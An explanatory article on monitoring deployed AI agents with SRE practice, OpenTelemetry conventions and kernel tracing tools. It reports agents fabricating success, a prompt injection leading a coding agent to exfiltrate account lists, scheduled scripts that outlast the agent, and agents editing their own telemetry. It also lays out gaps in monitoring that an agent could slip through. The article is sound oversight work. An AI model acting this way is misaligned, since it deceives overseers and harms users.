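# Using site reliability engineering and observability to monitor deployed AI agents

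## What does site reliability engineering offer to people who oversee AI agents?

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is a way of running large online services. Software engineers measure how a service behaves, set numerical targets for it, and write programs that alert someone when it is about to miss one. Google began developing SRE in 2003, and other companies have since adopted it. Many of them now use the same software to monitor AI agents, which are language models that work in a loop, calling tools and acting on outside systems until they finish a task, such as answering a customer's complaint or repairing a program. *State of Agent Engineering*, a late-2025 survey of 1,340 people by the toolmaker LangChain, found that 89% of organisations could observe their agents in some way and 62% could inspect individual steps. Most respondents worked in technology, so these shares are probably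 lower among businesses in general.

The people who oversee agents include more than the engineers who run them. A compliance officer or auditor may have to answer for what an agent did with a customer's money, and much of what they can learn about it comes from data engineers collect for their own purposes.

### Where the practice came from

In the *Introduction* to Google's book on SRE, Ben Treynor Sloss, who coined the term, recounts taking charge of a "Production Team" of seven engineers in 2003. At the time, companies usually had developers write the software and system administrators keep it running, largely by hand, so the operations staff had to grow as traffic did. Developers wanted to release new features, but administrators were wary of changes because they were on call for outages, most of which follow a change (Google puts the share at roughly 70%). Administrators added launch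 reviews, and developers tried to avoid them by calling their launches "incremental updates".

Google staffed operations with software engineers and capped their manual work at half their time, so that they would spend the other half automating that work. It settled disputes over releases by setting a numerical limit on failures. The business decides how reliable a service has to be, short of perfect, and the limit is the amount of failure that target allows. Developers may take risks with new releases as long as failures stay within the limit. Once failures reach it, releases can stop for the rest of the quarter.

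Treynor Sloss also set the rule that software should interpret monitoring data and notify people only when they need to act. An alert means someone must act immediately, and a ticket means someone must act within days. Everything else goes into logs, which nobody reads unless something prompts them to. This is sensible for a web service, but when an agent does something harmful, a complete record of the action can sit in storage unread.

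### One request through three services

Suppose a shopper opens the page for a pair of shoes. The request reaches an API gateway, which receives outside traffic and passes it to a backend service. The backend service queries a database for the price and stock. Each of the three services emits data about its part of the work, which engineers call telemetry. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* uses the same three services to explain the basic terms.

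A span records one timed step. It has a start, an end, a parent, and named attributes such as the address the shopper requested and the status code that came back. The gateway's span covers the whole request, so it has no parent. It is the parent of the backend's span, which is the parent of the database's span. Together the three form a trace, the tree of spans for one request. Most tools draw a trace as a cascade of bars, so if the page took two seconds to load, an engineer can see that the database took most of that time.

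A log is a time-stamped message that a service writes as it works. On its own, it often doesn't show which shopper's request it was about. A metric is a number aggregated over many requests and a period of time, such as the share of requests that failed in the last five minutes. Engineers tend to notice a problem in the metrics and then open individual traces to find where it began.

Site reliability engineers use three more terms when they set targets for what they measure. A service level indicator (SLI) is the measured share of events that were good, such as the share of page requests that succeeded. A service level objective (SLO) is the target for that indicator over a period, such as 99.9% over four weeks. The error budget is the share of events that can be bad without missing the target, or 1 minus the SLO. In an example from Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a 99.9% SLO allows 3,000 errors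 in 3 million requests.

Engineers distinguish monitoring from observability, though most teams practise both on the same data. Monitoring means watching for known faults, for example by setting an alert for when the failure rate exceeds 1%. Observability means being able to use the data to answer questions nobody thought to ask when they built the service, such as whether failures affect only shoppers with a certain browser and a certain discount code. Engineers can answer that question only if the spans already carry both details. Honeycomb's *Observability vs. Monitoring for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether people must choose their questions before a failure or can form them afterwards. Honeycomb sells observability software and has an interest in making the difference look large, but the distinction matters for agents because their failures are harder to list in advance.

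OpenTelemetry is an open standard, with software, for producing and moving telemetry. It began in 2019 as a merger of two overlapping projects, OpenTracing and OpenCensus. Because the standard is shared, a company can switch to a different product for analysing telemetry without rewriting the code that emits it. More than 12,000 people from over 2,800 companies have contributed, according to CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026), in which the project's host foundation declared it mature. The standard includes semantic conventions, which are agreed names and meanings for what telemetry records, and contributors are now writing conventions for what agents do.

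### What changes when the service is an agent

*Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) describes an agent as a program that runs in a loop, with a model deciding at each pass what to do next. For example, when a customer writes to a refund agent that some headphones arrived broken, the agent looks up the customer's orders, reads the refund policy, calls the payment system and replies that the money is on its way. Everything from the customer's request to the agent's final reply is one run.

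An ordinary refund page takes the same steps in the same order every time because a programmer fixed them. An AI agent handling refunds may check the policy first in one run, ask for a photograph in another and skip the policy in a third, so engineers cannot list every valid path beforehand and use that list to trigger alerts when a run departs from it.

Now suppose the customer has two orders and the agent refunds the wrong one. The payment system receives a well-formed request from a permitted caller, carries it out and returns a success code, so nothing in the trace looks like an error. Stopping the agent doesn't bring the money back, whereas a shopper whose page fails to load can usually try again.

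In *Agent System Operations*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) measured how much this last difference matters. They built 32 small tasks, some of which were order updates where the agent had to pick between two records, and ran each task three times. In 72 of the 96 runs they planted a fault, for example by making the agent pick the wrong record or skip a policy check. Every order update left a permanent audit entry, so they could score the system's final state separately from the safety of the steps that led to it.

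| What happened during the run | Final state correct | No unsafe operation |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Repair after the run had failed | 99.0% | 50.0% |
| Interruption during the run, then repair | 97.9% | 87.5% |

Repair after the event corrected nearly every record but made no run safer. Interrupting the agent midway helped, and in the failures that remained, the agent had done something irreversible before the next check. The detector caught all 72 planted faults with no false alarms, but it should not be expected to do as well on live traffic, where faults are not planted and tasks are larger. The gap between the two columns is more likely to carry over to live traffic, because it comes from the irreversibility of the actions rather than the quality of the detector.

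### Five questions for an overseer

Someone responsible for the refund agent must be able to answer five questions about any run. These questions combine demands that engineers, standards bodies and security agencies have made separately.

1. What did the agent do?
2. On whose authority did it act?
3. Did it stay within its instructions?
4. Is its claimed result true?
5. Can someone stop it in time?

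A trace comes closest to answering the first question, provided it records which order the agent refunded and for how much, not just that it called the payment system.

It is harder to establish whose authority an agent acted on. If the agent logs in with a developer's account, the payment records will show the developer. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes Google's rule that each agent working on its own live systems has an identity distinct from any human's and receives access only when it needs it. The US standards agency NIST addressed the same problem for business in a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The project would examine ways to trace an action to the agent's identity and then to the human who delegated the permission, according to Biometric Update's *NIST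 concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and partner agencies in other countries lists privilege escalation and "accountability gaps" among the risks of agents.

Sometimes no single step shows whether an agent followed its instructions. Wang and colleagues give the example of a patient who asks an agent to move an appointment but to keep the old one until a new slot is certain. The agent cancels first and then finds no free slot. Both calls can succeed technically, but the agent made them in the wrong order, and only the patient's request specifies the right order.

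The fourth question hardly arises for ordinary software, which reports its status accurately. But Steinder and Franke cite research in which agents under pressure fabricated success or hid evidence of failure. Even when an agent does neither, "your money is on its way" is a sentence the model generated, and only the payment records can confirm it.

SRE traditionally measures how fast a team restores a service, but an irreversible action has to be stopped before it happens. Papapanagiotou and colleagues therefore require that every agent action be easy to interrupt, and that any system an agent touches offer a rehearsal mode which predicts the effect of an action without carrying it out. Many companies are far from meeting these requirements. Sekuj (2026), in *New Monte Carlo Research*, reports on a survey of 260 engineers and managers at large organisations. Among the engineers and architects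 who thought their organisation had deployed agents too fast, 36% could not disable or roll back a failing agent within minutes, and 63% had already found an agent using data or systems they had not known about. Monte Carlo sells monitoring tools, and these percentages describe only the respondents who already felt unprepared.

### The case for reuse and the case against

SRE is a practical way to oversee agents because most of the tools and practices it needs are already in place. A company with an on-call rota and an OpenTelemetry pipeline can send its agents' spans to the same dashboards as its database's spans, and a single trace can then cover both the agent and the services it used. A new prompt or model version is a change to a live system, and SRE teams already know how to release a change to a few users first and withdraw it if the metrics worsen.

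SRE also expects components to fail sometimes and manages failure as a rate, which suits a component that behaves differently from one run to the next. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing agents in companies, concludes that SRE's concepts transfer "with meaningful adaptation", provided that reliability also covers the quality of an agent's decisions and the cost of each operation, not just whether the agent responds. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* already counts a success code with the wrong content as an error, and adds that only end-to-end tests can catch it. Many teams would benefit from much simpler monitoring. In Monte Carlo's survey, 52% of the engineers and architects were likely to learn of a failure from a customer's complaint.

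The objection is that these methods depend on failures being visible and countable. An indicator needs some way to mark each event as good or bad. In Google's worked example, responses with a server error code count as failures and all others as successes, so the wrong refund would count as a success. Correctness is most of a refund agent's job, but Google's *Service Level Objectives*, which urges every team to track correctness, calls it "usually not an SRE responsibility to meet" because it tends to depend on the data rather than the infrastructure.

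Counting is also difficult. Steinder and Franke argue that nobody has settled what the unit should be. They say a single model call is too small, a whole run takes a lot of resources to examine, and judging how an agent tends to behave would require many repetitions, which live operation does not provide. An error budget also treats bad events as interchangeable and permits some of them. Treynor Sloss exempted pacemakers and anti-lock brakes from that reasoning, and some agents have access to things that should be exempt too.

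Papapanagiotou and colleagues, who are engineers at Google, concede that conventional telemetry is "inherently limited to detecting known failure modes". A dashboard may also show no problems because the checks themselves are broken. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of one agent system in live use, mentions 67 checks that had silently run on empty strings for months. In LangChain's survey, 89% of organisations had some form of observability, but only 37% evaluated their agents' live runs.

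How much site reliability engineering can offer depends largely on how fully an operator can specify what a good agent run is. A program can check the rule "Refund only the order named in the complaint" against the order database, but it can't check "Refund only customers whose complaint is fair" that way because no record shows whether a complaint is fair.

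## What does a standard trace record about an agent?

To check that the refund agent paid out on the right order, a program needs a record of the order number. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions for generative AI list and name the details for monitoring software to record, but the default settings leave out the order number.

### From model calls to agents

When companies began building products on language models, each maker of monitoring tools invented its own names for what the models did. A company that switched tools had to rewrite its instrumentation, the code that emits telemetry. OpenTelemetry formed a working group in April 2024 to agree on shared names. Greptime, which sells a database for telemetry, recounts in *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) that the group began with single calls to a model, covering which model answered, how long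 it took and how many tokens it used. A token is a fragment of text, often part of a word, and providers charge by the token.

OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability*, a 2025 blog post, later argued that agents needed common conventions too, because formats tied to one vendor or framework would lock users in. OpenTelemetry has since added names for evaluation results (version 1.38), the Model Context Protocol, or MCP (1.39), and workflows (1.41). MCP is a common way for agents to use tools that run in other programs.

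The group has also changed names it had already published. In version 1.37, it replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` as the attribute for the model's provider. It also replaced the separate event for each message with three attributes that hold the whole conversation, because long conversations produced so many events that engineers struggled to query them.

### Five kinds of span

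Every attribute in the conventions has a requirement level. Software must always record required attributes. It must record conditionally required attributes when a stated condition holds, which is often that the value is available. It should normally record recommended attributes, and it records opt-in attributes only if the operator turns them on.

| Span | Step it records | Required in every case | Opt-in |
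|---|---|---|---|
| `create_agent` | Setting up an agent, usually on a provider's service | Operation, provider | System instructions |
| `invoke_agent` | One run of an agent | Operation, provider | Messages, system instructions, tool definitions |
| `invoke_workflow` | A process that coordinates several agents or other AI steps | Operation | Messages |
| Model call, usually `chat` | One request to a model and its response | Operation, provider | Messages, system instructions, tool definitions |
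| `execute_tool` | One use of a tool | Operation | Arguments, result |

The April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires an `invoke_agent` span to record only the operation's name and the provider's name in every case. It requires the agent's name and version, the model and the conversation's ID only under certain conditions, and it recommends token counts. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends, but does not require, an attribute for the tool's name on an `execute_tool` span, although the span's title should also include that name.

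Later in April, OpenTelemetry split `invoke_agent` into one span for agents that run on a remote service and another for agents that run inside the caller's own program. The same instrumentation that traces the program can record every model call and tool call made by an agent running inside it. If the agent is remote, an overseer sees only the request and the reply unless the provider supplies spans for the steps in between.

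The same version added `invoke_workflow`, which frameworks use differently. CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, has a separate concept of a "crew" and should report it as a workflow. Google's ADK treats the coordinator as another agent and reports `invoke_agent`. Two companies could therefore run the same process and count different numbers of agent runs.

### The refund agent's trace

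Take the agent that refunded the wrong order, and suppose the broken headphones were order 1042 ($89) and it refunded order 1067, a keyboard ($120). The agent reaches the order system and the payment system through MCP, and reads the policy with a function in its own program. With invented numbers, the trace might look like this:

```
invoke_agent refund-agent                13.5 s   12,530 in   276 out
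├── chat model-a                          2.1 s    1,840 in    62 out
├── tools/call find_orders (agent)        0.4 s
│   └── tools/call find_orders (server)   0.3 s
├── chat model-a                          2.6 s    2,310 in    48 out
├── execute_tool read_policy              0.3 s
├── chat model-a                          3.9 s    4,120 in    71 out
├── tools/call issue_refund (agent)       1.2 s
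│   └── tools/call issue_refund (server)  1.1 s
└── chat model-a                          2.8 s    4,260 in    95 out
```

The last two columns show token counts. The title of an MCP tool span comes from the protocol's method, `tools/call`, but the operation name is still `execute_tool`.

The model calls took 11.4 of the 13.5 seconds, so a faster payment server would barely help. The input grew with every call because the agent resends the whole conversation to the model, along with the latest tool result. The refund policy alone added about 1,760 tokens.

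Under the default settings, an overseer can see that the agent looked up some orders, read the policy and issued one refund, but not that it was the wrong refund. If the agent had refunded the headphones, as it should have, the trace would have had the same spans in the same order with the same success codes. The durations and token counts would have differed slightly, as they do between any two runs.

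The next table lists the main attributes and the oversight question each one helps to answer.

| Attribute | Level | Value in this run | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | Required | `execute_tool` | What did the agent do? (only the type of step) |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | Required | The model's provider | None |
| `gen_ai.agent.name` and `gen_ai.agent.version` | Conditionally required | refund-agent, 2.3 | On whose authority? (only which agent) |
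| `error.type` | Conditionally required after an error | Absent | Is the result true? (only for technical failures) |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | Recommended | `issue_refund` | What did the agent do? |
| Token counts | Recommended | 12,530 and 276 | None |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Opt-in | Order 1067, $120 | What did the agent do? Did it stay within its instructions? |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Opt-in | Refund accepted | Is the result true? (only the tool's reply) |
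| `gen_ai.system_instructions` and `gen_ai.input.messages` | Opt-in | The refund rules and the complaint | Did it stay within its instructions? |
| `gen_ai.output.messages` | Opt-in | "Your money is on its way" | None, since this is the claim that needs checking |

Most of the useful rows are opt-in. Even when an operator switches everything on, none of the attributes on the agent page identifies the customer or employee the agent is acting for, or the permission it used to move money. An operator can add attributes for these, but other companies' tools will not recognise them.

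It is also hard to tell from a trace why an agent acted as it did. If the trace includes messages and arguments, a reader can compare the refund with the complaint and see that the agent chose the wrong order, but not necessarily why. Version 1.41 added a count of the tokens a model uses for reasoning, which shows how much the model reasoned but not what it reasoned about.

A full trace also doesn't establish that the result is true. The payment server's "refund accepted" response is accurate, but the customer still hasn't received any money back for the headphones.

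Software normally sends a span after its step has ended, because the span includes the end time. The `issue_refund` span therefore reaches a dashboard after the money has moved, which is too late to stop the agent.

### Why the content is missing by default

The default is deliberate. Instructions, messages and model outputs are often long and likely to contain personal data. The client spans page gives storage costs, regulation and the need for separate access rules as reasons for leaving them out. It offers operators three ways to proceed:

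1. Record no content, which is the default.
2. Record the content on the spans, which suits testing, or live systems whose telemetry storage meets the privacy rules that apply.
3. Store the content elsewhere and put a reference to it on the span, which is the recommendation for live systems with sensitive data or a lot of telemetry.

Storing content outside the trace lets a company give its engineers the traces and restrict the conversations to a few authorised reviewers. But the standard doesn't yet specify how a span should refer to the stored conversation, and the page has a "TODO" where that rule belongs. Each company therefore has to devise its own method, which an outside auditor has to learn before opening any conversations. Instrumentation may also truncate long messages, which could remove the sentence in a complaint that identifies the order.

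The software that uploads content should also run whether or not the company keeps the trace, so a reviewer may find a stored conversation with no matching spans.

The operator of a refund agent can instead add the order number and amount to the `issue_refund` span as two custom attributes. These distinguish a refund on order 1067 from one on order 1042 without storing any of the conversation.

### Metrics, token counts and grades

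OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* requires a metric for the duration of each operation and recommends another for token use. Both are histograms, which count how many operations fell into each of several ranges.

Neither metric has the agent's name among its standard attributes. They break the figures down by operation, provider and model, so a company that runs a refund agent and a sales agent on the same model cannot tell from these metrics which agent has doubled its token use. To find out, the company has to add the agent's name itself or use the spans. The recommended ranges for duration stop at 81.92 seconds, which is long enough for most model calls. But if a company measures whole runs this way, a two-minute run and a two-hour run are counted in the same top range.

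Token counts are also hard to compare across providers because providers count cached input differently. Many providers keep a cached copy of the earlier part of a conversation and charge less for reading it again. Some report a single input total, while others report cached and fresh tokens separately. Under the standard, instrumentation should add the types together. If 4,120 of the 4,260 input tokens in the refund agent's last model call came from the cache, the span should show 4,260. A library that copies the provider's figure for fresh input would show 140. According to Greptime, version 1.40 added instructions for calculating Anthropic's input tokens because Anthropic's billing differs from OpenAI's.

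Spans and metrics can give different token counts even when the instrumentation follows the rules. The span should include every input token, cached or not, while the metric must use billable tokens if the provider reports both billable tokens and tokens used. Summing all the spans in the refund trace counts every token twice, because the `invoke_agent` span already shows the total for the run. An operator who wants to stop an agent when its token use passes a limit therefore has to specify which count the limit refers to.

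OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* also defines an event, `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, for recording an assessment of a run. A person, a program or another language model may make the assessment after the run ends. Only the name of the evaluation, such as "Relevance", is required in every case. A score and a readable label are conditionally required, and an explanation is recommended. The label clarifies the score, since a 1 may mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another.

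This event is the closest thing to a record of whether the agent's claim was true, but it has no attribute for who or what did the grading. A "pass" from a program that compared the refund with the order database looks the same as a "pass" from a language model that judged the agent's final message convincing. Operators who use both kinds of evaluation should at least give them different names.

### How the spans join into one trace

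Each span carries the ID of its trace and the ID of its parent span. Within a single program, OpenTelemetry's software keeps track of both. When the agent calls another program, such as the payment server, it has to send these IDs with the request, which engineers call context propagation. Otherwise, the payment server's span would not appear under the agent's span.

The IDs travel in a short piece of text called `traceparent`. It contains a version number, a 32-character ID for the trace, a 16-character ID for the calling span and a flag that tells the next program whether the caller is recording the trace. In the refund run, the process has four steps:

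1. The agent's program opens a span for its call to `issue_refund`.
2. It writes the trace's ID and that span's ID into `traceparent` and sends them with the call.
3. The payment server reads them and opens its own span with the same trace ID, naming the agent's span as the parent.
4. Both programs send their spans to storage separately, and the monitoring product uses the IDs to assemble the tree.

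Web services put `traceparent` in the header of an HTTP request. MCP puts it inside the message, in a field called `_meta`, because an agent can also start a tool server on its own machine and exchange messages with it without HTTP. OpenObserve, another monitoring vendor, points out that the same method works for local and remote servers.

Before this convention, the agent produced one trace and the tool server produced another, with nothing to connect them. When both sides follow it, the server's span is nested under the agent's. MCP spans also have their own attributes. Koog's *Mcp*, a documentation page for an agent framework, lists the method name as required and the protocol version and session as recommended. If other instrumentation has already created a span for the tool call, the MCP software should add its attributes to that span instead of creating a duplicate.

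A joined trace can supply some of the missing content. The payment system is ordinary software, and its engineers may well record the order number on their own spans. An overseer can then follow the agent's call to the payment server and find order 1067, even though the agent's side recorded no arguments.

The chain can break in several places. In the simplest case, a tool server ignores `_meta` and starts a new trace. A server may also look for the context under a different name. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal that settled the naming warns that prefixing `traceparent`, as MCP normally does for keys in `_meta`, "will break traces and log correlation". Software between the agent and the server can also drop the field. A package description on Socket reports that MCP's July 2026 release candidate reserves the unprefixed names and requires transports to pass them through unchanged.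 The same release candidate deprecates MCP's own logging in favour of OpenTelemetry.

Sometimes the agent's own software fails to attach the context. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, logs the error and continues the tool call, because "Telemetry must never fail the tool call itself". This is the right choice for the customer waiting for a refund, but the run then finishes normally with part of its trace missing, and nobody finds out unless they read that log or notice the gap.

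Some programs have no instrumentation. Adding it to each new agent framework takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). That post describes a test in which a team of agents writes the instrumentation and engineers review the plan and the code. Tracing is also weak for programs that an agent starts from the command line, as coding agents do constantly. These programs can receive the context through environment variables, which are settings inherited at startup, but in 2026 OpenTelemetry was still asking for help to stabilise that method.

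When the chain breaks, the server's span is usually still stored, but as a separate trace, so an investigator who starts from the agent's run won't find it.

When a conversation spans several runs, only the conversation's ID connects their traces. For example, if the customer writes back the next day to ask about the headphones, the agent starts a new run with a new trace. The OpenTelemetry standard requires the conversation ID only when it is available, and an application that manages its own chat history has to add it. Honeycomb's display of agent runs requires both a conversation ID and an agent name on the agent's spans, so a trace can follow the standard and still lack what a particular product needs to display it.

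### Is the standard stable?

Two articles from June 2026 disagree about whether the conventions are stable. Business Tech Navigator reported that the working group had released "the stable specification" of the conventions from its new repository. *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, found that all the conventions were still marked "Development", OpenTelemetry's label for parts that may still change.

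The repository's history supports Rubinlake. Up to version 1.41, OpenTelemetry included the generative AI conventions in its general releases, always with the Development label. OpenTelemetry (2026) created a separate repository for them on May 5, and it had 123 open issues later that month. The old page now contains only a notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, with a link to the new address. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article by Wang (2026) for the vendor TrueFoundry, found that as of August 21 the repository still marked the conventions as Development and had no official release. The June report of a stable specification was therefore wrong. The mistake is easy to make because OpenTelemetry as a whole graduated as a mature project the same year.

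An unstable standard causes its users the most trouble when a name changes. Suppose an operator has an alert that counts failed model calls where `gen_ai.system` has a certain value. An engineer then upgrades the instrumentation, which now writes `gen_ai.provider.name` instead. The query still runs, but it matches nothing and returns zero, so the alert never fires again. A dashboard using the same query would look the same as if no calls had failed.

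OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* states that instrumentation that emits version 1.36 or earlier of the conventions should keep doing so by default and switch to the newest names only when the operator changes a setting. This protects existing dashboards, but two programs in one company can then use different names for the same thing, and a single trace may contain both. The overview gives the cutoff as version 1.36, while the same notice on the agent page gives 1.34.

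Critics mostly object that the conventions are unfinished. Rubinlake calls OpenTelemetry the right layer for connecting AI traces to a company's existing monitoring, but rates it only "Trial" because the conventions aren't stable. Wang sees a substantial opportunity but warns that the vocabulary is "not a finished universal schema". An overseer could also object that the conventions require too little, since software can meet the unconditional requirements for an agent's run by recording only the operation type and a vendor name.

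The maintainers have reasonable answers to much of this. They moved the conventions to a separate repository so they could revise and release them without waiting for the rest of OpenTelemetry. Freezing the names early would have meant keeping bad choices, such as the separate event for every message, which they dropped in version 1.37. Because few attributes are required, very different frameworks can use the same conventions, including those with no agent names or conversation IDs to report. Greptime, which has built a demonstration system on the conventions, considers the core concepts settled and calls adopting them now "a reasonable bet".

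That is probably right for engineers who use traces to fix current problems, since a renamed attribute breaks only a few queries, which take some time to fix. But auditors may need to compare a refund from January with one from November, when the attribute names have changed in between. A company that keeps traces for auditors should store the version of the conventions with each trace, and test after every upgrade that its alerts still detect the failures they should.

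## Where are the instruments placed, and can the agent affect them?

The spans in the refund agent's trace came from software inside the agent's program and the payment server. A company can also collect telemetry at a gateway that the agent's traffic passes through, from the model's provider, or from the operating system. These places differ in what they show an overseer about a run and in who controls the recording, which for some agents includes the agent itself.

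### Four places to collect telemetry

| Place | What it can show | What it misses | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's program | Prompts, model calls, tool calls, people's approvals | What a command does after it starts, unless the command emits its own telemetry | Developers, and anything else that can edit the program or its settings |
| A gateway between the agent and its tools | Every request that passes through, and the reply | Functions inside the agent's program, local commands, traffic by other routes | The company's platform or security team |
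| The model provider | Everything the model read and wrote, and its internal activity | Whether a tool really ran and what it changed | The provider |
| The operating system's kernel | Programs started, files opened, network connections | What happens on other machines | Whoever administers the machine |

Recording inside the program gives the most detail about the agent's steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, records two spans for every tool call, one for the wait for permission and one for the execution. An overseer can therefore see how long a command waited for approval, which would be hard to learn anywhere else.

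Much of this detail is off by default. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* gives the setting that users of VS Code Copilot, a coding agent, have to turn on before it emits any telemetry. Claude Code's tracing is also off by default, according to Anthropic, and its spans leave out prompts and tool content unless an operator includes them. Even when tool content is included, the trace contains no output from a tool call that raises an error. Claude Code passes the trace's ID to the commands it starts, but not the address of the company's collector, so the steps inside a command appear in the trace only if someone has configured that command separately.

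Administrators can fix where Claude Code sends its telemetry for everyone in the company. But a developer, or a settings file in the code repository the agent is working on, can still switch off one type of telemetry, such as logs, unless the administrators lock that setting too.

A gateway is a separate program that relays requests. Portkey sells one that sits between agents and models and exports prompts, replies and token counts without changing the agent's code. A gateway between the agent and its tools works the same way. It would record the refund agent's calls to `find_orders` and `issue_refund`, including the order number, because those calls go to other programs. It would miss calls to `read_policy`, a function in the agent's own program. It would also miss a refund that the agent requested directly from the payment system, so the company should give the payment password to the gateway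 and not to the agent.

A model provider sees far more agents than any of its customers do, but less of each one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from thousands of customers. The researchers had no reliable way to group requests into runs, so they examined each call alone. They couldn't tell whether the financial trades the model ordered took place, and they believed many apparent data thefts were tests. Their figure of 0.8% for irreversible actions is Claude's estimate from these isolated calls, so it is rough at best.

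In the refund run, the provider would see the model's request for a $120 refund on order 1067. It would also see "refund accepted", because the agent sends each tool result back to the model. But that reply would reach the provider only through the agent program, so the provider couldn't confirm that the payment system had sent it.

Providers have a source of data that their customers lack, which is the numbers inside a model as it runs. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring for the company's internal use of its models, beginning with activation probes, small classifiers that read these numbers. Only whoever runs the model can use such probes, so a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines could use them too.

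### How AgentSight reads from the kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system. A program must make a request to the kernel, known as a system call, to open a file, start another program or use the network. On Linux, an administrator can use eBPF to load small programs into the running kernel that record system calls as they happen. The kernel first checks that each of these small programs will finish and will not corrupt memory.

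A list of system calls is hard to interpret without knowing what the agent was trying to do. It might show a shell writing to a file, which could be the task a developer requested or an attack. The agent's trace has the opposite weakness, since it might show that a script ran successfully but not what the script did. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, built a tool that joins the two records in five steps:

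1. An eBPF program attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic, in a shared library such as OpenSSL. It copies requests to the model before encryption and replies after decryption.
2. Another eBPF program records new processes and selected system calls, such as those that open files or network connections.
3. A filter in the kernel keeps only the events from the agent's process and the processes descended from it.
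4. Software outside the kernel links each model reply to the actions that followed. It checks whether the acting process descends from the agent, whether the action came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether a filename, address or command from the reply reappears in the system call.
5. A second language model reads the joined record as a security analyst would, and returns an explanation with a confidence score.

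Suppose a model replies with a command to run `test_refunds.py`. If a child process of the agent opens that file 200 milliseconds later, all three checks in the fourth step agree.

Zheng and colleagues ran three programming tasks with Claude Code, three times each with and without AgentSight, and found that AgentSight added an average of 2.9% to the running time. They also tried it on three problems. In one, a coding agent building a project followed the project's instructions to a web page with a hidden prompt, then sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. AgentSight also detected a research agent repeating the same failed web search, and showed that a team of six coding agents was losing time waiting for files that others had locked.

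These cases show that the joined record contains enough information to explain a failure when one occurs. Zheng and colleagues give no false positive rate, so an operator can't tell from the cases how often the second model would flag harmless runs.

### Actions that outlast the agent

AgentSight does not track actions that happen after the agent has finished. For example, an agent might write a script and schedule it to run every hour. The operating system's scheduler then starts the script after the agent has exited. AgentSight's filter discards the event because the scheduler does not descend from the agent, and the hour's delay is also far outside AgentSight's half-second window.

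*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a numbered label to whatever the agent touches. Any process the agent starts inherits the label, and so does any file that process writes. Any process that later opens or runs the file picks up the label, even if it does not descend from the agent. Network connections carry labels in a similar way. Each new prompt starts a new label, linked to the old one, because a single label would soon cover most of the machine.

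Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on a malicious scheduled script and on an instruction that one session had planted in a file for a later session to read and obey. AgentLoupe traced each back to the exchange with the model where it began. Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight would have missed these links because of its design, but they leave a side-by-side test to future work. They also haven't measured how often labels spread to unrelated events or fail to spread when they should.

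The labels take extra time. Both teams measured how much longer similar tasks took with monitoring than without it:

| Task | AgentSight, measured by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, measured by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe, measured by Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

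Differences of a percentage point or two are probably noise. Compilation even measured 0.1% faster with AgentLoupe running and its labels switched off than with no monitoring.

Most companies are more likely to encounter eBPF through OpenTelemetry than through either research tool. On October 30, OpenTelemetry (2026) released the first stable version of its eBPF instrumentation, which produces ordinary metrics and traces from uninstrumented programs. It recognises calls to the main model providers and MCP servers, so it can fill some of the gaps left by uninstrumented tools. But it mostly follows requests between programs, and its listed features do not include recording the commands an agent runs or the local files it opens.

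It also records little of what the agent and the model wrote unless someone configures it to. OpenTelemetry requires a separate setting for each provider's message format and doesn't capture the underlying web traffic by default. In version 0.10.0, capture was limited to 262,144 bytes in each direction, which a long conversation can exceed. Recording application details such as an order number may still require instrumentation inside the program.

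Kernel collection is much harder for an agent to affect than a setting in its own program, as long as the agent runs without administrator rights. Zheng and colleagues contrast their approach with "assuming a cooperative agent" and call the places they observe tamper-proof, which is too strong. Loading eBPF programs normally takes administrator rights, and an agent that has those rights on the same machine can interfere with them. If a program encrypted its traffic with a library that isn't being probed, the record would also contain its system calls but no prompts until someone attached a probe in the right place.

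### When an agent can edit its own monitoring

Site reliability engineers generally assume that the service they observe doesn't choose what it reports. A database emits its own telemetry, but programmers decided what it would contain, and the database follows the same rules on every request until they release a new version. It may lose data when it crashes or runs out of memory, but it doesn't reconsider in the middle of a query whether to report an error.

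The refund agent fits this assumption fairly well. It writes some of the text in the telemetry, including "your money is on its way", but none of its three tools can access the monitoring settings.

A coding agent can affect much more. It edits files and runs commands, often with all the permissions of the developer who started it. The telemetry settings may be in a file it can edit, and the code that emits spans may be in the repository it is repairing. An agent could change either to hide something, or because it misjudged what a cleanup task covers. In both cases, the missing records come from the runs in which the agent did something it shouldn't have, so a failure rate calculated from the remaining runs will be too low.

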